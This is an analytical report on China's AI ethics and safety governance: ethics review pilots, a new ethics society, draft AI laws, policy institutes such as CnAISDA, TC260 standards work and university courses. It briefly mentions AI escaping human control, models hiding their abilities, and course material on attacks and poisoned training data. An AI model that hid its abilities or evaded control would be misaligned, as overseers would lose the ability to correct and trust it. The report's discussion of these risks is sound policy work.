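Official statements suggest that the review system is still incomplete. The industry ministry's science and technology department acknowledged that companies lack technical means, complete standards and tools for governing AI ethics. In May 2026 the ministry began a pilot programme in provinces and cities that host national pilot zones for AI, to find practical ways of running reviews and service centres. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists "emotional dependence" among the reasons for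 the pilot. Two state institutes are planning standards on risk assessment, committees and reviewers' skills. Until those standards exist, two universities could follow the rules and still judge the same chatbot quite differently.

A common complaint about ethics committees is that review becomes a formality, and the design of the Chinese system gives some grounds for it. A project leader decides whether to apply, a committee paid for by the leader's employer judges the application, and the same employer investigates any breach. An institution that wants results quickly has reasons to approve. Outside members, conflict-of-interest rules, the two-thirds vote and, for listed projects, a panel the university does not choose could counter that pressure. The design alone does not show how often committees fail or succeed.

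Chinese scholars have also criticised the wider system. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in late 2025 that China's AI rules suffer from weak implementation, poor coordination and unclear authority, according to AI Safety in China. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the academy's university, told a conference in November 2026 that science ethics in China lacks action rather than consensus. Jiang's explanation, in Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026), was that ethical positions are hard to carry out because they have principles but no concrete standards. Neither scholar was discussing AI ethics committees in particular, though a committee applying the words "reasonable" and "sufficient" in the 2026 measures would face the problem Jiang described.

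### The national ethics society

Jiang was speaking at the first annual meeting of the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, founded at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026, more than four and a half years after the 2022 directive called for such a society. Its first president is Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fudan houses the secretariat, and the China Association for Science and Technology supervises the society, according to China Science Daily's *中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026). The association also helped issue the 2023 measures, so the society has close official ties.

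Mei said that the society would connect the natural sciences, engineering, the humanities and the social sciences. Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) lists the society's other tasks as work on ethical norms and standards, professional advice, education and training, academic integrity and exchanges with other countries. AI will be one of several subjects for the society, and Xinhua's longer Chinese report mentions the gene-edited babies scandal before the risks of AI.

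The society cannot approve projects or punish researchers. It could still affect reviews, because the 2026 measures allow scientific societies to write detailed norms and guidelines for their own fields. If its members wrote the standards that Jiang finds missing, committees would have firmer criteria to apply.

### Three draft AI laws

Ethics review covers research and development, and other rules cover particular kinds of service. Several groups of legal scholars want a general AI law that would rank above these rules, and three have drafted one. None of the drafts has official standing. A group led by Zhou at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote one, and a second came from the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. Scholars at Nanjing University Law School, led by Chen Kun, released the third as "AI Basic Law 1.0" on 9 April 2026.

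The two earlier drafts run to about thirty pages each and would regulate AI comprehensively, while the Nanjing draft has thirteen pages. Chen had argued in 2025 for a basic law alongside three separate statutes on risk, on promoting innovation and on the use of AI by public bodies. The Nanjing draft is that basic law, so it leaves most details to later rules, but it would give rights to people affected by AI and limit the state's own use of it.

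The drafts take different approaches to severe risks. Zhou's group proposed a "negative list" of AI that would require a government permit to develop or offer. The scholars in Beijing would instead place extra duties on "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain scale. Chen's group would ban some uses outright, including terrorism, harm to national security, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. It would classify many other activities as high-risk, from medicine and the courts to systems whose capacity for social mobilisation or automated decisions "may trigger systemic risk". Nearly all of these dangers come from what people do with AI. Loss of control would have to fall under systemic risk, where a later statute could address it explicitly.

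In the same essay of late 2025, Zhou went further than any of this. He cited warnings from leading AI scientists that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. An ethics committee can already stop a project at its own institution, but the State Council could stop a whole line of work across the country. Zhou wanted this power to follow the passage of a general law, and acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs such a law yet.

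Official signals about an AI law have shifted repeatedly. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later programmes were vaguer. In April 2026, the month of the Nanjing draft, state media published two articles arguing against a unified law, one on the ground that "conditions are not ripe". By July, however, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that China intended to speed up AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, promised faster work on a basic and comprehensive law.

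Three days later, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which would have to vote on an AI law, closed its session without adopting one. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee adopted laws on subjects from corruption to Antarctica and ratified the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

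## Research centres and policy institutes

Most of the experts who wrote China's AI principles and draft laws work in universities and institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. The main bodies that deal with AI ethics and safety are these:

| Body | Founded | Parent or host | Head | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics centre of the Beijing Academy of AI | By 2019 | Beijing Academy of AI | Zeng Yi (founding director) | Beijing AI Principles |
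| China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance | November 2019 | Chinese Academy of Sciences; University of Cambridge | Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Workshops, translations |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | September 2024 | City of Beijing | Zeng Yi | Safety research and tools |
| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | By 2019 | Tsinghua University | Fu Ying | Talks with American experts |
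| Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) | April 2020 | Tsinghua University | Xue Lan | Policy reports, annual forum |
| Berggruen centre | 2018 | Peking University; Berggruen Institute | Song Bing | Philosophical work on AI |
| Ethics committee of the Chinese Association for AI | After mid-2019 | The association | Chen Xiaoping | Discussion among researchers |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | State-backed | Zhou Bowen | AI models, safety tests |
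| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance | July 2025 | Fudan University | – | Commentary, capacity building |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Before 2017 | Industry ministry | Yu Xiaohui | Model tests, company commitments |
| Concordia AI | By 2023 | Independent | Brian Tse | Newsletter, annual reports, risk monitoring |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | February 2025 | Network of eight institutions | None announced at launch | International events |

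Budgets are hard to find, but a centre's parent organisation gives some idea of who funds it. For example, Beijing's municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises Beijing-AISI, according to the Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University, which works with the institute. The Berggruen centre is unusual in having a private foreign sponsor, the Los Angeles institute of the investor Nicolas Berggruen.

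### Ethics centres in Beijing

The **Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence** is mainly a laboratory that develops large models. Zeng Yi, who researches AI modelled on the brain, was the founding director of the academy's Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development. After the Beijing AI Principles, he led the work on a set of principles about children, according to a profile from the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

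*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of government-linked bodies that do similar work to foreign AI safety institutes, judged that the Beijing academy had contributed most to safety by bringing people together. The academy's annual conference included a forum on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, with foreign speakers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In March 2025 the US government put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer. Researchers are still allowed to talk to the academy, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers later that year, predicts that many will hesitate because the limits are unclear.

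Zeng also co-founded the **China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance** with the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. It opened in Beijing on 4 November 2019, with guests from the British embassy, the science ministry's AI research centre and the Beijing academy. Its fellows include Pascale Fung, who later worked with Etienne to compare the Chinese and European principles, and Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The centre has organised workshops and a translation series, and in 2020 its members wrote a paper together on the barriers to cooperation between cultures.

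The most recent highlight on the website of the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance is from 2021, but the collaboration has continued. In 2025, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who replaced Price as co-director, launched an international research network on AI development and governance. They are also listed first among the contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, a report with contributors from CAICT, the Beijing academy and Alibaba Cloud.

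Song Bing, another fellow of the China-UK centre, runs the **Berggruen centre** at Peking University, which brings Chinese philosophers and AI researchers together. The **Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence**, a professional society, was still considering an ethics committee when Gal wrote. It later formed one under Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China. The committee gives researchers a place to discuss ethics, but it has no power over their projects and is much less visible abroad than Zeng's centres.

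### Tsinghua University

Tsinghua has the largest concentration of people who work with foreigners on AI policy. The **Center for International Security and Strategy** deals mainly with foreign policy, but it runs a long-standing dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The **Institute for AI International Governance** does policy research rather than technical work. It holds an annual international forum and organised official side events at United Nations meetings in July and September 2026. Some of its research concerns domestic problems. According to the summary of one paper on the institute's website, citizens contact their government less when an AI system answers them.

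Elmgren and Guest found that Tsinghua's governance institute (I-AIIG) and security centre share many staff. I-AIIG's staff page lists one person as both its vice dean and the security centre's deputy director. Fu Ying runs the security centre and is honorary dean of I-AIIG. Andrew Yao chairs I-AIIG's academic committee, and Zeng has been its chief scientist for AI ethics while working at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

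**Xue Lan**, the institute's dean, is a scholar of public policy who held senior posts in Tsinghua's policy school from 2000 to 2018. He is also dean of Schwarzman College, whose master's programme takes about 80 per cent of its students from outside China. *Lan Xue*, a profile by the publisher KeAi, lists him as chair of the science ministry's expert committee, a counsellor of the State Council and a member of the standing committee of the China Association for Science and Technology, which supervises the new ethics society. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* says he also sits on a United Nations committee on public administration and took part in a discussion on Capitol Hill in May 2026. Two months later he explained AI's risks in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper.

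Andrew Yao brings scientific prestige to AI safety in China as the country's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Born in Shanghai, raised in Taiwan and educated in the United States, he later moved back to China and took Chinese citizenship. The "Yao Class" at Tsinghua, a small undergraduate programme, has trained the founders of several leading AI companies. In 2024 Xi Jinping sent Yao a public letter of praise. That summer Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new and much more powerful species, and that without action "we are going to be eliminated".

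According to AI Frontiers, Fu Ying was one of the highest-ranking women in the history of China's foreign ministry and has been the main public spokesperson for CnAISDA since its launch in 2025.

The overlaps can make a list of signatories look broader than it is. In 2024 *Science* published an article on extreme AI risks by 25 experts from several countries, including Yao, Xue and Zhang Yaqin, the founder of Tsinghua's AI industry institute. Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) shows that all three also had posts at the governance institute.

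### Shanghai, CAICT and Concordia AI

**Shanghai AI Laboratory** is a state-backed institution that exists mainly to support China's AI industry and make technical breakthroughs. Under its director, Zhou Bowen, it has also become one of the country's main producers of safety tests and has published a framework for managing severe risks. Zhou's "45-degree law" holds that safety should improve at the same rate as capability, so that a graph of one against the other would follow the diagonal.

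Fudan University hosts the much newer **Center for Global AI Innovative Governance**, which opened at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. Its task is to provide "international public goods" and help build widely accepted global rules, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), a typical publication, is a commentary by two research assistants that summarises an expert assessment by more than 100 authors. It is too early to tell whether the centre will produce much original research.

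**CAICT**, the industry ministry's main think tank, is closer to government than any of the universities. It published an AI *anquan* framework in 2018 and has tested AI products as a third party since then. It manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the group behind the 2019 pledge, and this role helps it persuade companies to submit their models. Elmgren and Guest suggest that companies have a commercial reason to take part in the tests, since they can show a good score to customers. CAICT also does the work of a centre for AI cooperation with the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies.

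Carnegie Council's *Brian Tse* describes **Concordia AI** as a social enterprise in Beijing and Tse as its founder and chief executive. It is not part of a ministry or university. It publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China and an annual report on the subject, and in July 2026 it launched the second version of a platform that monitors the risks of advanced models. Much of what readers of English know about Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI, but it also takes part in the events it covers, co-writing Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework and organising workshops with Tsinghua. This involvement gives it good access to the field and also a reason to consider the field important.

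### One expert's many posts

Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists twelve positions for Zeng, some on bodies that have since finished their work. He is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he runs a laboratory and an international centre for AI ethics. The science ministry later appointed him to the expert committee that Xue chairs. He also joined the AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, which guides the ethics review system that universities must follow.

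Abroad, he was on UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics, the World Health Organization's group on AI in health, and the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. He has also warned the UN Security Council in a briefing that advanced AI might cause human extinction. None of his posts lets him issue regulations, but an adviser with this range of posts can take an idea from a UN meeting to a ministry committee and tell foreigners what Chinese officials are considering.

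Zeng is also co-chair of the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing organisation that grew out of an annual event held by the Chinese government. On 20 March 2026 he chaired the committee's symposium on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Beijing-AISI, which he heads, co-organised the programme that included the symposium (World Internet Conference, 2026). Xue advises the same committee. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, is a vice-chair, according to a notice about responsible AI standards (World Internet Conference, 2026). Wei is also Zeng's deputy at Beijing-AISI. Zeng and Wei could therefore represent four organisations between them when meeting a foreign visitor.

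### The rival bids for a national institute

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for serious risks. China sent a delegation to the summit but had no such institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of how China got one, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

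Academics first raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. At the Beijing academy's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea when the physicist Max Tegmark spoke about it. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. In July, Yao and Zhang Yaqin publicly called for an institute. Some supporters took encouragement from the Party's decision that month, which included a clause on AI *anquan* but did not promise an institute.

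Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. On 8 July, Shanghai's city government set up a Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory as a partnership between Shanghai AI Laboratory and a local testing centre. Beijing followed with Zeng's institute on 3 September, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The institute's English abbreviation, Beijing-AISI, includes the usual short form for an AI safety institute, which made its ambitions fairly clear. In October it hosted a meeting with the British institute. By then, Zeng had shown an audience at the United Nations a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and an unsigned website with the same Chinese name had appeared.

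In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, a November 2024 article, Elmgren and Guest gave several reasons for the delay. One was this rivalry, made worse because foreign institutes differed so much that China had no fixed model to copy. Another was pride, since Chinese leaders wanted to lead on AI governance and copying a British and American invention would not help. A third was the risk that China would set up an institute to join a Western-led network and then not be invited. When the network met in San Francisco that month, China was not among its ten founding members, though individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings.

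Canada had already divided the work of a national AI safety institute among existing organisations, and France and India did the same in January 2025. China could use this model to avoid choosing between Beijing and Shanghai, without creating a new agency.

### The launch in Paris

In early February 2025, an English-only website with several broken links appeared for the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The association launched on 11 February at a side event that the Tsinghua governance institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute ran at the AI summit in Paris. China's official delegation, led by Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

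CnAISDA has eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of AI
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, a second think tank under the industry ministry

Singer and colleagues call this last member the most surprising, because it had done little international work on AI. It coordinates more than twenty bodies, including the semiconductor industry's association, so it may be there to provide administrative help. It may also be there to argue for industrial growth.

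DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that Beijing-AISI and the new Shanghai safety laboratory were both missing from CnAISDA's membership. The association's website still lists the people behind them, Zeng and Zhou, among its experts, and their main employers are members. Tsinghua has the strongest position in the association. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university, and most of the members' experts who have publicly expressed concern about catastrophic risks work there.

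Singer and colleagues credit the outcome to "policy entrepreneurs", experts who use their standing and contacts to get government to adopt an idea. Yao, Xue and Fu had learned of safety institutes through their foreign contacts, and they proposed a version that suited Chinese leaders. It gave China a seat in international discussions, put no new duties on companies and needed no new bureaucracy. This explanation fits the sequence of events well, but the government has not published its reasons, and people who promote an idea tend to emphasise their own role in its success.

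The association's Chinese name means "development and safety research network", while its usual English name puts safety first and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues suspect that the organisers wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. If so, Tsinghua did not do this consistently, since the headline of I-AIIG's English report on the launch, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), puts development first.

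The founding document proposes that the United Nations serve as the main forum for AI risks, with national safety institutes sharing their practices alongside it. Including exchanges outside the UN was a change for China, which had usually preferred to keep such matters within it. The document also covers terrorism, disinformation and help for developing countries. The English version calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警) about such systems and does not mention thresholds. Setting a threshold requires deciding in advance how much risk is too much, so a negotiator who relied on the English text might expect more than the Chinese text offers.

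### What CnAISDA does

CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government, but it does not test models. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. The British institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. Three of CnAISDA's members (CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing academy) do test models, but under their own names, as they did before the association existed.

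CnAISDA held its first large event, a three-hour plenary session on development and safety, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. None of the conference's main sessions had been explicitly about AI safety before. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission told the audience that the members had founded the association "with the support of the government". Fu had written this in February, but no official had publicly confirmed it. At the same session, Yu Xiaohui of CAICT warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

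The session also produced a revised version of the voluntary safety commitments for companies that CAICT and its industry alliance had first released in December 2024. The drafters added a promise to join international discussions of AI safety and broadened a clause on frontier risks, but did not define those risks. Accounts of who signed differ. Concordia AI counted five new companies beyond the original seventeen, while AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and other important companies were missing from the second round. Both could be true if the organisers simply added the new names to the old list.

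The association has continued to meet foreigners. In March 2026 its experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a group that organises talks between Chinese and foreign scientists. On 18 July 2026 it held a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Yao spoke about the risks of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented new work on automated safety tests, which I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) credits to a Tsinghua team, not to the association.

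In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that China's planned world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as the country's main channel for AI safety diplomacy. That organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, opened in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. CnAISDA still exists, and Tsinghua's report still describes it as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. The two could coexist, since the new organisation brings together governments, while CnAISDA brings together experts.

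### From the laboratory to the standards committee

Zhou Bowen gained a more direct way to influence companies in March 2026, when TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, put him in charge of a new working group on AI *anquan*. Another TC260 group, which also covered quantum computing, had previously done most of this work. SESEC translates the new group's subject as "AI security" and Concordia AI as "AI safety", and its membership fits both translations. One of Zhou's four deputies is Wei Kai of CAICT. The others come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, and a state centre that evaluates information technology security.

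The group's job is to survey existing standards, propose an overall system and write new standards. When it first met on 31 March, it had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese branches of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*. Members discussed eight proposals for new standards and five standards already in progress. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended its second full meeting, in Shanghai in May, which had 16 proposed standards on the agenda, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

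At the first meeting, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and look for ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The most advanced projects are more ordinary, and two of them would become mandatory national standards, much stronger than the frameworks TC260 has published so far. One sets basic requirements for companion chatbots, and the group's leaders expect to publish it in April 2027. The other would require human intervention in AI agents' high-risk operations, as well as activity logs and an emergency shutdown. China Mobile, a state telecommunications company, is leading the drafting. Some participants object that nobody has settled what an "agent" is and that binding rules could hold back an immature technology.

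In April, TC260 listed the assessment of companies' "AI security capability maturity" among its priorities for the year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In July, Xu Jia, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model" at CnAISDA's closed-door evening. The similar names suggest, but do not prove, that Zhou's laboratory is working on the standard that Zhou's committee wants. If so, a university or laboratory that wants to change what companies do may get further through this working group than through another set of principles.

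### Concern at home and influence abroad

Foreign analysts disagree about what these institutes are for. Some treat them as evidence that influential people in China take severe AI risks seriously. MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, lists CnAISDA and statements by Chinese experts in its collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Others focus on the Party's aims. Johnson argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that building artificial general intelligence would let China tie its models to Party-state governance and then export them. CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, argues in *Red Lines* (2026) that the Party treats advanced AI as a tool of political control and competition between great powers. On that view, an institute that helps write global safety rules could also help make them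 favour Chinese products and politics.

The sceptics have considerable evidence to cite. Several of the bodies describe their purpose partly as influence. Beijing-AISI's mission, as the Liu Chao Lab presents it, includes amplifying "China's voice" on AI. The Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a think tank that belongs to the state's foreign-language publishing group, co-hosted CnAISDA's evening in July 2026. When Fu announced the association in the *South China Morning Post*, she also defended open-source models, which Chinese companies lead in producing. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has warned that releasing powerful models could lead to catastrophe, but Fu argued that openness makes faults easier to find. Her argument has supporters in many countries, but it also suited China's industry.

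However, the experts have done some things that people seeking only influence abroad would have had little reason to do. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing academy and Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory with close military ties, co-wrote a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence in 2021. That was two years before any country had a safety institute for China to match. Yao gave his starkest warning at a conference in Shanghai, and Xue has discussed the risks in the Party's newspaper.

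Singer and colleagues think that the experts' concern is genuine but that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. This explanation fits the evidence better than either of the simpler views, and it accounts for why such prominent people ended up with an association that had no staff. Official priorities also support it. In late 2025, according to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that general AI might escape human control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

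An institute's willingness to publish results that embarrass Chinese companies is a better sign of commitment than any statement. CAICT has found high risks in some Chinese models but usually withholds their names, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If it named them, the companies it depends on might stop cooperating. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have gone further by publishing a joint risk analysis of 18 leading models, including Chinese ones.

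## Courses, textbooks and teachers

Students in professional engineering master's programs in China, including those in AI, must study engineering ethics. This is probably the strongest national rule requiring future AI developers to study ethics, and it did not come from AI policy. Some universities also teach AI ethics or the technical side of AI safety, but they have much more freedom to decide whether to offer these courses and what to cover.

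### AI degrees since 2018

The Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) set universities four targets for 2020: create 100 degrees that combine AI with another subject, write 50 textbooks of international standard, put 50 high-quality courses online, and open 50 AI schools or research centres. The ministry named seven subjects for the textbooks and online courses to cover, all technical, including machine learning and computer vision.

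The word for ethics, *lunli*, does not appear in the Chinese text of the plan, though the ministry wanted AI teaching to draw on law, sociology and psychology. Outside teaching, it encouraged universities to set up think tanks to research AI's effects on employment, the law and national security. Beijing's city government wrote its own plan for AI and education to carry out the national one, and added calls for work on AI's potential risks, legal solutions and models of governance.

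By June 2018, 71 Chinese universities had set up 86 specialised or interdisciplinary AI subjects, according to a bulletin from North China University of Water Resources and Electric Power. The Ministry of Education approved the first 35 undergraduate degrees in AI in March 2019, and about 180 more universities won approval a year later. These figures don't show how much ethics the degrees contain.

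The Party and cabinet offices dealt with teaching more directly in their 2022 directive on science ethics. They wanted ethics to be an important part of degrees in relevant subjects and encouraged universities to offer courses on it. This is weaker than the directive's instruction on ethics committees. A university could reasonably claim to have complied by adding a lecture or two to an existing course.

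### The compulsory course for engineers

Some universities taught engineering ethics before there was a national course, which dates from August 2016, when the committee that oversees professional engineering degrees issued a standard syllabus. Shantou University, for example, started a course in 2008 that covered engineers' social obligations, intellectual property and safety criteria, according to The Embassy of Good Science's *Design and Development of a Course in Professionalism and Ethics*.

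The committee invited four professors to speak at the launch forum at Tsinghua, all of whom study engineering and technology through philosophy or the social sciences: Li Bocong, Cong Hangqing, Wang Qian and Li Zhengfeng. The last three edited the 2016 textbook *Engineering Ethics*. An executive from the steel company Baosteel was also on the list of speakers.

The committee then had to find people to teach the course. It planned four rounds of training during university holidays and hoped to finish within a year. In July 2018 it was recruiting for the fourteenth round, a three-day class in Harbin with about 100 places. It was open to administrators and teachers of technical subjects, so some of the new ethics teachers probably had little background in ethics.

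The course became compulsory the same year. *关于制订工程类硕士专业学位研究生培养方案的指导意见* (2018), the committee's guidance on master's programmes, made engineering ethics one of three common courses, alongside political theory and a foreign language. It requires at least 24 credits of coursework but sets no minimum for ethics. The Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen gives two credits for 32 hours of *Ethics in Engineering and Research*, which includes research integrity, professional ethics and research on human subjects. Two credits would be about a twelfth of the required coursework. The rule applies only to professional degrees, which prepare people for industry. It does not cover academic master's programmes in computer science, whose students may be more likely to go into AI research.

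A newer version of the guidance, *工程类硕士专业学位研究生培养方案指导意见* (2026), still makes ethics compulsory but refers to courses "of the engineering ethics type" (工程伦理类). A university could probably meet this requirement with a course on AI ethics. The guidance also calls for more AI courses and more use of AI in teaching, but does not connect either with ethics.

Hao He (2026), in *Engineering Ethics Curriculum Development from an Engineering Philosophy Perspective*, reports that earlier researchers criticized these courses for carrying few credits, using old case studies, covering little new technology and having a severe shortage of teachers who understand both ethics and engineering. Hao He also describes engineering ethics as a form of ideological and political education, the Party-directed teaching that all Chinese universities provide. The 2018 guidance supports that description, because its first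 requirement for graduates begins with support for the Party's leadership and then lists social responsibility and professional ethics in the same sentence.

### The dialectics of nature

Many Chinese philosophers of technology come from a discipline called the dialectics of nature (自然辩证法). It is named after an unfinished work by Friedrich Engels, who argued that nature develops according to the same general laws of change and contradiction as human society. In the People's Republic it became the Marxist philosophy of science, and master's students in science and engineering still take a short course in it as part of their political education. From the 1980s the field expanded to include Western philosophy of science, the social study of science and the philosophy of technology. The official list of academic disciplines now calls it philosophy of science and technology, but several journals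 and societies have kept the older name.

Chinese AI ethics had an academic base before the 2017 plan. Philosophers who wanted to write about robots or algorithms could already hold posts in a recognised discipline, supervise students and publish in its journals. A required course also gave universities a reason to employ them even where few students chose to study philosophy.

The *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* shares its name with a book by Engels, but it also publishes work that does not depend on his ideas. *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, by Zhang, Zhou and Zheng of the philosophy and science department at Southeast University in Nanjing, reports a survey of which ethical problems in AI people notice most. They took their central idea from the American researcher Batya Friedman's "value-sensitive design", in which engineers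 consider human values from the start of a project, and they analysed the answers with a statistical model.

Philosophers of technology are also prominent in work on more advanced AI. In July 2026 Fudan University published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on the risks and ethics of superintelligence by Yang Qingfeng and others. At least three of its nine expert advisers are philosophers of technology: Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Liu Yongmou of Renmin University and Yan Hongxiu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The title page separately lists two scientific advisers, one from Fudan's school of data science and one from the engineering school at Manchester.

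Teachers with this training are well placed to discuss how a technology changes work, responsibility or people's idea of themselves. They are less likely to be able to show students how to test whether a model hides its abilities, which computer scientists usually do. Some people come to the subject from other disciplines, as Chen Xiaoping did from robotics. Lawyers have books such as *人工智能的伦理和治理* (2020), on AI ethics and governance, which a civil law website recommended to its readers. It starts from the premise that AI is now so deeply involved in human decisions that it is no longer an ordinary tool.

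### What the courses contain

Chen's textbook, *人工智能伦理导引* (an introduction to AI ethics), is the first recommendation on the AI ethics website of the University of Science and Technology of China, where Chen teaches. The twelve papers and articles listed below it give some idea of how the university approaches the subject. Three present Chen's own views, including the proposal that AI needs a new model of innovation guided by justice (公义创新). Four are about value-sensitive design. Three are technical papers by the computer scientist Xin Yao and colleagues on training models to meet several goals at once, and one of the papers applies the method to fairness. The last two discuss machines that could make moral decisions and the claim that algorithms are never neutral.

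The site also recommends three books. Two are philosophy: Peter-Paul Verbeek's study of how designed objects influence moral choices, and Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which argues that modern technology gives people duties towards future generations. The third is an economics book about ageing populations. The list includes no law or political theory. Jonas comes closest to discussing catastrophe, but he wrote long before modern AI. None of the books is more recent than 2021, so a student who relied on them would miss the debate about large language models.

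Technical courses have almost the opposite balance. The Beijing Institute of Mathematical Sciences and Applications offered BIMSA's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025) to graduate students and professionals in April 2025, and Tsinghua's Qiuzhen College listed it too. Alexey Zaytsev taught it in English in five sessions, about twelve hours altogether:

1. The first lecture explains the transformer, the design behind most language models, and which choices of architecture matter for safety.
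2. The second follows a model through training and points out where problems can enter, for example through contaminated data.
3. The third is about hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. Students learn to detect them by checking answers against a database or by asking the model the same question several times.
4. The fourth covers attacks, including inputs designed to make a model misbehave and "poisoned" training data, along with defences.
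5. The fifth covers alignment, meaning how to make a model act as people intend. It includes training on human feedback, training on a written set of rules, and the unsolved problem of supervising systems that are hard for people to check.

Students may not have heard the fifth lecture, because the short programme on the same page lists its subject as alternatives to the transformer, a topic with no particular link to safety. Either way, the course has no lecture on law, ethics or misuse by criminals, and loss of control could come up only as part of alignment.

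At Peking University, Yang Yaodong and Zhu Yixin teach "Large Language Models and Alignment" to graduate students and senior undergraduates. Tsinghua students can also take it. The description on Zhu's *Teaching* page mentions theory, algorithms, hardware and accelerated computing but not alignment, though Yang researches alignment and presumably teaches more of it than the description suggests.

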